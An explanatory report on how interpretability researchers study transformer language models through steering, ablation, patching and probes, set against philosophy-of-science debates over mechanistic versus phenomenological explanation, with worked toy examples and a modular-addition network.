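# Mechanistic and Phenomenological Evidence in Interpretability

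## Interventions on a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Most of this work now concerns language models, which take in text and compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training sets the numbers that determine these computations, called the model's weights. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, researchers have to investigate the trained model. One of their main methods is to make an intervention, a deliberate change to something inside the model, and record what happens to the output.

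Suppose a researcher finds a vector, a list of numbers, that makes a model's text more cheerful on many prompts when she adds it to the model's internal state, and she reports having found how the model represents cheerfulness. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe a similar experiment in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They recorded a model's internal state on the words "Love" and "Hate", took the difference, and added it while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The model continued with an insult without the addition, but with it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Human readers also notice such effects. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) describes an evaluation by other researchers, with 190 participants, in which steering amplified the target emotions in model text.

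The imagined researcher has shown that adding this vector, at this place and strength and on these prompts, makes the text more cheerful. She has not shown that the vector is present when the model writes a cheerful sentence unaided, or that the rest of the model uses it then. She also has not ruled out that the model represents cheerfulness in other ways. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this last point about refusal, noting that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of the ways the model represents refusal, or only part of one. Turner and colleagues present their technique as a way to control output, and the claim about representation is the imagined researcher's own.

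Phenomenological evidence is about what a model does under stated conditions, including when a researcher changes its internals. Mechanistic evidence is about which parts of the unmodified model are involved in that behaviour, what each part contributes, and how their organisation produces it.

In physics and the philosophy of science, a phenomenological (or phenomenal) model describes how a system behaves and leaves out the parts that produce that behavior. The word does not refer here to conscious experience, as it does in much other philosophy. The Ginzburg–Landau theory of superconductivity is phenomenological, whereas the later BCS theory explains superconductivity by the collective interactions of electrons with vibrations of the material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists phenomenological models among the kinds that scientists use. *A Philosophical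 Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) applies the term to language models, contrasting mechanistic explanations with models that only re-describe the phenomenon.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, an old and much-studied OpenAI model, this vector has 1,600 entries.

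Each layer holds several attention heads and one MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). These components compute something from the residual stream and add the result back to it. If h is the residual stream on entering a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

where Attn(h) is the sum of what the heads write. Everything goes in by addition, so the residual stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the components so far. Barez and colleagues give this additivity as a main reason why transformers lend themselves to this kind of analysis.

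Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from them, and writes a transformed version of that average into the current position. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result (in the simplest case, negative numbers become zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. In symbols, MLP(h) = W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The neurons are the entries of σ(W₁h + b₁).

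An activation is any vector the model computes at a given layer and position, such as the residual stream or the output of one attention head. A direction is a fixed vector in the same space, often proposed to represent a concept.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the probability that each token comes next.

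### A toy model and the logit difference

The definitions are easier to compare in a model small enough to work out by hand. This one has one attention head, one MLP layer, a residual stream with two entries, and only two possible next words, "wonderful" and "awful". All its numbers are invented. Its two prompts are "I loved every minute. The film was" and "I hated every minute. The film was".

The head reads a sentiment score s from the opening sentence (3 for "loved", −2 for "hated") and writes (w·s, 0) to the stream, where the weight w = 1. The MLP layer takes the first entry x of the stream and writes (max(0, x + b), 2), where b = −2. The logit of "wonderful" is the sum of the two final entries, and the logit of "awful" is the second entry.

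| At the token "was" | "loved" prompt | "hated" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Head writes | (3, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| MLP layer writes | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Final residual stream | (4, 3) | (−2, 3) |
| Logits: "wonderful", "awful" | 7, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Logit difference | 4 | −2 |

The logit difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, here logit("wonderful") − logit("awful"). The second entry of the stream raises both logits equally, so it cancels out. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a realistic example with the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Here logit(Mary) − logit(John) reflects the components that favour Mary over John, but not those that only make some name likely. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*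 (2024) recommends the measure for the same reason.

The logit difference also suits the additive structure of the residual stream, since a component that writes a fixed amount shifts the difference by roughly that amount, whatever the other components write. The same shift can change a probability by very different amounts. In the toy model, a rise in the logit difference from −1 to 1 takes the probability of "wonderful" from 27% to 73%, while a rise from 4 to 6 takes it from 98.2% to 99.8%. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the difference also rises when an intervention merely lowers the wrong answer's logit, so they advise looking at the separate logits as well.

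### Changing activations

Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its output. If a component outputs a(x) on prompt x, zero ablation replaces a(x) with 0, mean ablation replaces it with the average of a over a dataset, and resampled ablation replaces it with a(x′), where x′ is another prompt. The rest of the run then proceeds normally, so later components respond to the altered residual stream.

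On the "loved" prompt, zero ablation of the head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0. The head wrote 3 of this directly, and the other 1 came from the MLP layer, whose first output falls to zero without the head's contribution. Mean ablation leaves a logit difference of 0.5 if the head's average over many reviews is (0.5, 0). Resampling from the prompt "It ran for two hours. The film was" leaves 1 if the head writes (1, 0) there. The head's score on the "loved" prompt is therefore a drop of 4, 3.5 or 3, depending on the replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

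Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The clean run takes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The corrupted run takes an altered prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The patched run takes the altered prompt again, with one component's activation overwritten by the stored value: on x_corrupt, a ← a(x_clean). If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for that answer. To put a number on it, Zhang and Nanda scale the change in logit difference (LD):

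patching effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

A value of 0 means that the patch restored none of the clean result, and 1 means that it restored all of it. In the toy model, suppose the "loved" prompt is clean and the "hated" prompt is corrupted. Copying the head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run gives a logit difference of 4, an effect of 1. Copying only the MLP layer's output gives a logit difference of −1, an effect of (−1 + 2)/6, or about 0.17. Researchers call copying in this direction denoising and copying in the reverse direction noising. Noising is resampled ablation with a deliberately chosen source prompt.

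Steering adds to the activations instead of overwriting them: h ← h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way to compute v, the difference in means: the average activation on prompts that express a concept minus the average on prompts that do not. The paper treats it as a hypothesis that models encode emotion or sentiment in a low-dimensional form. Just after the toy head writes to it, the residual stream is (3, 1) on the "loved" prompt and (−2, 1) on the "hated" one, so v = (5, 0). With α = 1, steering on the "hated" prompt moves the logit difference from −2 to 4. With α = 2, the logit difference is 14 because the MLP layer amplifies the excess. Neither prompt produces a difference close to that without steering.

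Turner and colleagues built each vector from a single pair of prompts. Adding a vector for weddings to GPT-2 XL at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. The effect was present at the first layer, grew until the sixth and then declined. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes steering as fragile in general, with effects that depend on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the model's architecture.

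### Changing weights

Ablation, patching and steering affect a model only while the researcher applies them. Weight editing and fine-tuning change the model itself, so they affect how it processes every later input.

In weight editing, a researcher picks a weight matrix and computes a change to it: W ← W + ΔW. Methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit do this to alter particular facts. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers first look for the MLP layers that seem to store the fact and then modify those layers. In the toy model, changing b from −2 to 0 raises the logit difference on the "loved" prompt from 4 to 6. The logit difference on the "hated" prompt stays at −2 because x + b is still negative there.

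Fine-tuning continues the model's training on chosen data by repeating the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ; D), where θ is all the weights, D is the data, L is the model's prediction error on that data, and η is the step size. The researcher chooses D, and gradient descent determines which weights change and by how much. Suppose D holds one sentence, "I hated every minute. The film was wonderful", and training may change only the head's weight w. With b back at −2 and η = 0.5, a single step takes w from 1 to about 0.12. The logit difference on the "hated" prompt rises from −2 to −0.24, as intended. On the "loved" prompt, which was not in the data, it falls from 4 to 0.36, because the step has weakened the head's response to both positive and negative sentiment.

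### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict some property of the input: ŷ = g(W_probe·h + b_probe), where g turns the score into a prediction. Probing does not change the model's computation. In the toy model, the rule "positive if the first entry exceeds zero", applied after the head has added its output, classifies both reviews correctly and leaves the logit differences at 4 and −2.

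High accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use it. Suppose the second entry of the toy embedding is 1 for film reviews and 0 for restaurant reviews. A probe could then tell the two apart every time, but changing that entry moves both logits together and never affects the choice between "wonderful" and "awful". Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but that is no evidence that the pond represents it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats steering as a stronger causal test than readout alone.

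A probe can also supply the direction for an intervention. Amnesic probing, a method that Barez and colleagues describe, takes the probe's weight vector p and subtracts from the activation its component along p:

h ← h − (h·p / ‖p‖²)p

The researcher then checks whether the output changes. With p = (1, 0), the toy residual stream after the head goes from (3, 1) to (0, 1) on the "loved" prompt, and the logit difference drops from 4 to 0.

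## Phenomenal models and mechanistic explanations

A researcher who has measured the effect of many interventions on the logit difference can often predict the next measurement. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether such a researcher can also explain anything, mostly using planets, gases and nerve cells as examples. They use "model" to mean a scientist's description of a system, such as an equation, a diagram or a computer program. In this sense, a language model would be the system, and the researcher's table of results would be a model of it.

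Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, drew the distinctions on which much of the recent argument turns. He treats a model as a mapping from inputs to outputs that resembles the mapping in the target system, and he calls it phenomenally adequate if the resemblance is close enough for the purpose at hand. One of his examples is Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen emits:

λ = 3645.6 · n² / (n² − 4)

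With n = 3, the formula gives 6,562 ångströms, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line, and higher whole numbers give other lines. The formula doesn't describe the structure of the atom. Ptolemy's epicycles likewise let astronomers predict where the planets would appear, but nobody now thinks they explain why planets move. Craver describes merely phenomenal models like these as complete black boxes.

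A model can fit the data closely without explaining the phenomenon. For example, a good model of a rooster's daily rhythm predicts the sunrise, but roosters do not cause it.

Craver responds to the objection that Ptolemy did explain the motion of the planets by arguing that explanations are more useful for controlling things. A phenomenal model can be used to answer some questions about what would happen if something were different, but an account of the mechanism also shows when the regularities in the phenomenal model will break down. To illustrate, he cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees, which can use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. Povinelli put a trap in the floor of the tube, and only three of seven chimpanzees learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. Those three kept using that end after he turned the tube over, which put the trap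 on top and made it harmless. Either end would then have worked, but their habit suggests that they had learned a rule about the ends of the tube without learning what the trap does.

Craver places mechanism sketches between black boxes and complete accounts. A sketch describes some of a mechanism's parts and leaves gaps. A question mark in a diagram marks a gap openly, but words such as "encode", "process", "represent" and "activate" can hide one. Craver calls these words filler terms because they name an activity without specifying what it consists of. They are harmless as placeholders, or where scientists could supply the details, as with "coding" in DNA. But if people forget that "encode" stands for an unknown process, they have only an illusion of understanding.

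Even a detailed model may describe the wrong mechanism. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that could produce the behaviour, while a how-actually model describes the ones that do. For example, two sticks with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, points out that a guess may happen to be accurate, and infers that the step from how-possibly to how-actually is a matter of evidence. On his reading, "sketch" describes how complete a model is, and "how-possibly" describes how well confirmed it is.

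### The Hodgkin–Huxley equations

Craver's main case comes from the study of nerves. At rest, the inside of a typical nerve cell is 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During a nerve impulse, or action potential, the voltage rises to about +35 millivolts and falls back again, as sodium and potassium ions cross the cell's membrane. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of this process in the giant axon of the squid. Their data came from a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage across the membrane at a chosen value while the experimenter measures the current. The central equation, as Craver gives it, is

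I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

Here I is the total current across the membrane and V is the voltage relative to rest. The four terms are the current that charges the membrane, the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak. Each G is a maximum conductance, which measures how easily the ion crosses when the membrane is most permeable to it. V_K, V_Na and V_l are the voltages at which each current would stop. The variables n, m and h run from 0 to 1 and set how much of the maximum conductance is available at a given moment. They follow equations of the form

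dn/dt = α_n(V)(1 − n) − β_n(V)n

where Hodgkin and Huxley chose the rate functions α_n and β_n to fit their recordings.

The exponents also came from fitting. According to an article in *American Scientist*, the potassium current starts slowly, which suggested that four independent events have to happen before it can flow. If each has happened with probability n, all four have happened with probability n⁴. This is 0.0001 when n is 0.1, about 0.06 when n is 0.5 and about 0.66 when n is 0.9, so the current stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply. For sodium, Hodgkin and Huxley imagined that three particles move through the membrane to open a path and a fourth can block it. If each of the three is in place with probability m and the blocking particle is absent with probability h, the path is open with probability m³h.

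From these equations, Hodgkin and Huxley derived the action potential's shape, height, threshold and speed along the axon, the cell's response just after an impulse, and several other features. They won a Nobel Prize for the work, but they had written in the 1952 paper that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they tentatively had in mind.

Craver does not attribute this to modesty, because Hodgkin and Huxley gave reasons. They could have described the sodium current with one variable, but used two because that made the curves easier to fit. They thought very different equations would probably have predicted the electrical behaviour just as well. Hodgkin later recalled realising that electrical data alone would yield only very general information about the kind of molecular system involved. They had also guessed wrong before. Huxley (2002) recalls in *From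 overshoot to voltage clamp* that their 1945 paper offered four possible explanations, all mistaken.

Hodgkin and Huxley knew that the membrane's permeability changes, that ions then flow across it, and that this flow is the current. Craver accepts this background as a sketch of the mechanism that partly explains the action potential. But they had no account of how the membrane changes its permeability. Their equations describe the course of that change but not its cause, so Craver calls this part of the model merely phenomenal.

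Other researchers filled the gap over the following decades. One of them, Bertil Hille, remembered that between 1965 and 1973 prominent scientists at meetings of the Biophysical Society would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare that it had no mechanistic implications. The word was then a filler term. Biochemists later isolated the channel proteins and worked out their composition. Craver draws from this history a list of tests for whether a supposed part is real. The part should have a stable set of properties and be detectable by several independent methods. Experimenters should be able to use it to change other things. It should exist under the conditions the explanation is about and be relevant to the phenomenon. Sodium channels pass all of these tests, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley's particles do not, even though the equations based on them fit the data.

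The potassium exponent of four slightly complicates this account, because *American Scientist* reports that the potassium channel turned out to have four subunits, each of which must activate before it opens. Craver acknowledges that parts of the equations match features of the channels, but he calls the match imperfect and "merely fortuitous". That seems too dismissive, since a gate with four parts would produce the slow start that led Hodgkin and Huxley to the number four. But his main point still holds, because in 1952 they could not distinguish this equation from others that would have fitted equally well.

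### The ideal gas law and the balloon

If describing a regularity does not explain it, many ordinary scientific explanations look doubtful. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, set out an objection of this kind that they find in James Woodward (2017) and Michael Rescorla (2018):

1. Mechanists hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if it describes the mechanism for that phenomenon.
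2. Mechanists hold that phenomenological laws describe regularities and leave out the mechanisms that produce them.
3. So mechanists must hold that phenomenological laws are not explanatory. Nobody could explain why a helium balloon expanded by citing the ideal gas law and the fact that someone had heated it.

Scientists explain things in this way all the time. If the argument works, mechanists have given a poor account of science.

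Woodward and Rescorla judge explanations by Woodward's interventionist theory. On that theory, X is causally relevant to Y if an ideal intervention on X would change Y, where "ideal" roughly means that the intervention alters X and leaves alone everything else that could affect Y by another route. A good explanation therefore supports answers about what would have happened if things had been different. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, does this for a balloon. (Here n is the amount of gas, R is a constant and T is the temperature in kelvins.)

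In an example from Siegel and Craver, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the balloon holds 3 litres at 20 °C and bursts at 3.2 litres, and that the pressure stays constant. The volume of the gas is then proportional to its absolute temperature. At 50 °C the gas would fill 3 × 323/293, or about 3.31 litres, so the balloon bursts. At 30 °C it would have filled about 3.10 litres, and the balloon would have survived. This law and the heating together explain why the balloon popped, without any description of the gas's molecules.

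Siegel and Craver agree with all of this but reject premise 1. They say that mechanists in their tradition recognise two kinds of explanation. An etiological explanation cites something's earlier causes, while a constitutive explanation shows how the parts of a system and their organisation produce what the system does. For the kidney's regulation of the blood's concentration, an etiological explanation would cite evolution or embryonic development, and a constitutive one would describe what the filtering units and tubules are doing now. Siegel and Craver therefore replace premise 1 with the weaker requirement that an explanatory model describe either a causally relevant antecedent of the phenomenon or a relevant feature of the mechanism underlying it. Anna's hair dryer is a causally relevant antecedent, so the conclusion no longer follows.

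The result changes if someone asks why gases expand when heated. The ideal gas law is now what needs explaining, and citing it would only restate the question more precisely. A constitutive answer would describe the molecules, which move faster in a hotter gas and strike the balloon's wall harder and more often, so the balloon grows until the pressure comes back down. Siegel and Craver compare citing the law here to saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", or that the hippocampus encodes memories because it has the function by which memories are encoded.

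They distinguish phenomenological laws from phenomenal models. A phenomenological law like the gas law states a dependence between quantities, and that dependence has a deeper explanation. The law can explain particular events if the dependence is causal. The regular link between falling barometers and storms is not causal, so it explains neither. A phenomenal model omits a mechanism's internal causal structure, so it cannot explain how the mechanism works. The same equation can be a phenomenological law or a phenomenal model, depending on the question it is used to answer.

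Craver is defending his own earlier position here, and his 2006 paper largely confirms that he has not revised it. He wrote then that Snell's law shows why a laser bends by a particular angle as it passes from water to glass, but not why light bends at all when it changes medium. The reply does not apply to every mechanist, however. Wesley Salmon, who did much to revive causal theories of explanation, did deny that the gas law explains, and Siegel and Craver suggest that Woodward was still responding to him.

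Rescorla's own example was Bayesian models of perception. These predict what a person will see from the light on the retina and the probabilities the perceptual system already assigns to different shapes and colours. Siegel and Craver treat them like the gas law. Such a model can explain why John saw a green circle on a particular occasion, but not why his visual system approximately follows Bayes' rule. Explaining that would require an account of how neurons store and combine those probabilities.

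### How much a constitutive explanation has to include

David Kaplan and Craver proposed a minimum standard in 2011, the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. As Siegel and Craver summarise it, a model offers more than a redescription of the phenomenon only if it reveals some details of the underlying mechanism. The model need not include every detail, and adding more does not by itself make it more explanatory. Woodward had defended network models of memory that abstract away from most facts about neurons. Under 3M, such a model can count as a constitutive explanation if it captures how the real retrieval process is organised, but not if it matches only the inputs and outputs of memory.

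Siegel and Craver think that intervening on the parts is not enough to meet the standard. They imagine a brain region that becomes active whenever people complete a memory from a partial cue. People can no longer do so after a surgeon removes the region, and stimulating it makes them report apparently complete memories. Each of these findings could be true of a region that does nothing to complete memories. The region might become active only after other regions have completed the memory, the surgery might have caused swelling in neighbouring tissue, and the stimulation might have spread to neighbouring regions. Siegel and Craver conclude that interventionism must be developed further before it can handle constitutive explanation, and they say that philosophers still disagree about how to do this.

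The distinction applies to steering. Steering the toy sentiment model on the "hated" prompt gives a logit difference of −2 + 5α for strengths α between 0 and 0.8, and 10α − 6 above that. At α = 1 the model favours "wonderful". "The model was steered" is a good etiological explanation of that output, because the model would have favoured "awful" without the addition, and also at α = 0.2, where the difference is −1. It does not explain how the unsteered model comes to favour "wonderful" on the "loved" prompt, which requires an account of the head and the MLP layer. The change of slope at 0.8 suggests that some later component has a threshold, but the formula does not identify the component. The formula would also be the same if something other than the head had written the −2.

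### Abstraction and models without mechanical parts

Some philosophers accept that explanation requires more than prediction but deny that it has to describe mechanical parts. In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?*, Levy (2014) defends the Hodgkin–Huxley model against Craver. He argues that the model deliberately omits molecular details, and thereby explains the whole cell's behaviour as the product of many low-level events. The potassium term shows how this could work. If a membrane holds a very large number of small gates and each is open with probability n⁴, the total conductance is close to G_K n⁴ whatever the gates are made of, so a chemical description of one gate would add nothing to this step.

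Craver and Levy disagree less about the equations than their conclusions suggest. Craver grants that the equations carry "considerable explanatory weight" once someone adds a circuit diagram of the membrane and an account of how the channels work. He objects to the equations without an interpretation, and to using them to explain why the conductances change. Levy's claim is about the behaviour of the whole cell, so one can accept that the model explains how many small conductance changes add up to an action potential and still want to know what opens a gate. Since 3M requires only some details of the mechanism, an interpreted Hodgkin–Huxley model would seem to satisfy it.

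Weiskopf goes further than Levy. He agrees with Craver that the Hodgkin–Huxley equation is phenomenal, but argues that cognitive psychology has models that explain without describing mechanisms at all. One of his examples is JIM, a 1992 model of how people recognise objects by sight. Its seven layers start with edges and go on to corners and axes, simple solids such as blocks and cones, the relations between the solids, and finally a guess about the object. Like people, it recognises objects well when an image is resized, moved or mirrored, but less well when the image is rotated.

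The brain may have no separate areas that correspond to JIM's layers. Weiskopf thinks this does not matter so long as the brain has a stable organisation that performs the same functions in the same causal order. JIM also makes distant cells fire in synchrony through links that act at infinite speed, which its designers knew to be false. Other cognitive models treat a mixture of processes as one. In a model of sentence comprehension that Weiskopf discusses, a single quantity called "activation" stands for neurotransmitter function, metabolic support and the connections between neurons.

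Weiskopf then applies several of Craver's own tests to the "attentional gates" in ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories. These gates raise or lower the weight of a feature, such as colour, when people compare objects. They have stable properties, their effects appear in several kinds of task, and experimenters can shift attention with rewards or distractions. Attention also plays a normal part in thought. Weiskopf argues that if these tests identify real parts, the gates count as real, even if no one finds a corresponding gate in the brain. He calls it "mechanism imperialism" to insist that such models must be either unfinished sketches or mere redescriptions.

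His case is strongest where people respond to experiments as the cognitive model predicts. He also says that researchers can run ALCOVE with different settings or damage it artificially, but this is weaker evidence because it shows control over a computer program rather than a person. JIM's infinitely fast links are harder to defend. The model may explain recognition given that the right cells fire together, but it doesn't explain the synchrony itself, and "link" closely resembles one of Craver's filler terms. Weiskopf would reply that filler terms are meant to be replaced, whereas JIM's designers expected to keep their links.

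Much of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as a part. Siegel and Craver would accept a cognitive model as an incomplete constitutive explanation if it captures the organisation of the real process. Weiskopf worries that the word "mechanism" loses most of its content if a process spread across much of the brain can be a "part", because the explanations that made mechanisms attractive, such as the explanation of the heart, depend on where the parts are.

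### Which parts, and which level?

Siegel and Craver describe what a constitutive explanation is, but scientists also need to know which one to give. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have not told scientists how to choose. She considers a neuron that releases neurotransmitter when, and only when, neurotransmitter reaches it, and gives four accurate descriptions of what happens in between. The first is the textbook description, whose steps involve receptors, ion channels and changes in voltage. The second replaces one of these steps with a vibration of the membrane that always occurs but has no further effect. The third divides the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next, and the fourth tracks every atom.

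All four describe organised parts that change according to regular principles, yet only the textbook version looks like a good explanation. A theory of causation can rule out the vibration. The quarter-neurons are harder to rule out because they do affect one another. Franklin-Hall applies Craver's tests and finds that the quarter-neurons pass. Ordinary instruments can detect their properties, experimenters can manipulate them to affect other things, and they exist in healthy cells. The properties they need to pass the signal on are as stable as the neuron's behaviour.

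Craver's later test of mutual manipulability does not exclude the quarters of a neuron either. It requires that intervening on a part can change the behaviour of the whole, and vice versa. Exposing the neuron to neurotransmitter changes the output of each quarter, and interfering with a quarter changes what the neuron does. Franklin-Hall also considers using whatever parts scientists recognise, but she rejects this because it describes scientific practice without explaining it.

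Craver's other requirements may give him a partial answer. He holds that an explanation should also account for the conditions that prevent or modify a phenomenon. The textbook description shows why tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, stops action potentials, but the quarter-neuron description does not. But if accounting for more conditions makes an explanation better, the atomic description should be the best. Many mechanists deny this and favour explanations that go one level below the phenomenon. Franklin-Hall replies that they cannot define "one level below" until they have said which pieces count as components. She also asks why opening the black box once would improve an explanation if opening each smaller box inside it would not.

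### Behaviour as evidence about mechanisms

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply this literature to neural networks and accept that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This makes finding the right parts somewhat less important, but it gives up on the kind of general rule that Franklin-Hall asked for.

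Williams and colleagues also object to treating behavioural and mechanistic research as opposites, a contrast they call "at best, misleading". Interpretability researchers already infer what a component does from the behaviour that follows when they ablate, patch or steer it. Before they can look for a mechanism, researchers also have to establish what it is supposed to do, which is largely behavioural work. Williams and colleagues note that behaviour then continues to constrain hypotheses about the mechanism. They recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown, and looking for behaviour that one algorithm would produce and another would not.

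Craver's account of nerve cells supports them on this. Hodgkin and Huxley's list of features of the action potential described behaviour, and any proposed mechanism had to reproduce all of it. Craver adds that two possible mechanisms may produce the same normal impulse but respond differently when an experimenter applies a poison or clamps the voltage. Even a by-product can help to decide between mechanisms. When sodium channels activate, a very small charge moves within the membrane. This movement apparently plays no role in the electrical activity of nerve cells, but a correct account of how the channel senses voltage has to explain it.

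Similarly, a study that only varies a language model's prompts can count against a proposed mechanism if the model fails on prompts where that mechanism should succeed.

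## What counts as a mechanism in a transformer

Anyone with a copy of a language model can list every addition and multiplication that turns a prompt into logits. Like Franklin-Hall's atom-by-atom description of a neuron, the list would be correct but far too long to learn anything from. Researchers who claim to have found a mechanism in a transformer mean something more selective, but they do not all mean the same thing.

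*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". In the narrow technical sense, it is research that finds the causal mechanisms by which a network turns inputs into outputs through its intermediate representations. A causal mechanism here is a function that maps cause variables to effect variables in a lawlike way. In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals, whether or not it shows causation. The other two senses are cultural and refer to the work of one research community, which grew up around AI safety, or to AI interpretability as a whole. These cultural senses classify papers by author or field, so they don't indicate what evidence a paper provides.

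Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish work on image classifiers from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. A year later, Nelson Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition, comparing the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that such definitions don't specify which methods are acceptable, and that many later papers count any inspection of a model's internals as mechanistic. A probe is mechanistic in this broad technical sense but not in the narrow one.

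Saphra and Wiegreffe's example of a mechanism in the narrow sense is a set of attention heads called induction heads. Given the text "ABABA", some heads search for an earlier "A", others attend to the token that came after it, and the model predicts "B". Researchers who work on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a detailed one, require a complete pathway from input to output. Induction heads don't meet this standard, because a complete account would also explain how the model detects a repeating two-token pattern and how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the standard excludes most early work in the field and that few researchers have adopted it.

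Barez and colleagues use a less demanding definition, under which an analysis is mechanistic if it examines the model's internals and establishes causes by intervening. They count steering as a suitable intervention, so the cheerfulness experiment from the start of this report would qualify. But they warn that changing a behaviour supports a much weaker claim than identifying its mechanism, so a study can meet both criteria without having found a mechanism.

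Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the explanations it seeks. They require four properties:

- Model-level: the explanation is about the network's own next-token probabilities. The system around the network also includes a rule for picking a token, and perhaps special prompts and tools. Reading a chatbot's written reasoning gives a system-level explanation.
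- Ontic: the explanation refers to things that really exist in the network. Ptolemy's epicycles would fail this test.
- Causal-mechanistic: the explanation follows a continuous chain of causes from input to output, with no unexplained gaps. A correlation, a general law or a statement of what something is for does not count.
- Falsifiable: the explanation makes testable predictions, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper.

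The claim that a certain vector represents cheerfulness is model-level, and an experiment could falsify it. But the claim does not describe the causal steps from the prompt to the cheerful word, and steering alone cannot show that the claim is ontic.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also match the model's activations. They accept that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for, since monitoring a model may need less detail than a safety guarantee. Their ban on gaps is so strict that even the induction-head account would fail it. The four properties therefore describe a finished explanation better than they describe most published ones.

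### A network that adds modulo 113

One small transformer has a nearly complete mechanistic description. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has one layer, with four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Its input is three tokens, "a b =", and at the last token it computes 113 logits, one for each possible answer.

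The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late generalisation that researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues claim that the network uses a four-step algorithm much like reading a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, because the hand passes the top of the dial and starts again.

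1. The embedding matrix turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. This places each number on a circle at the angle wa or wb. The frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network uses several values of k at once.

2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

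   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

   For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so this is only a weighted sum, and a matrix can compute it.

4. The output weights also add up the results for the different frequencies, so that logit(c) ≈ Σ α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)), where α_k is the weight on frequency k.

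A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. That happens here when a+b−c is a multiple of 113, so the network gives the correct remainder the largest logit without doing any division. Step 2 is the hard one because it needs products of two inputs. An attention head can compute these because it multiplies an input-dependent weight by an input-dependent vector.

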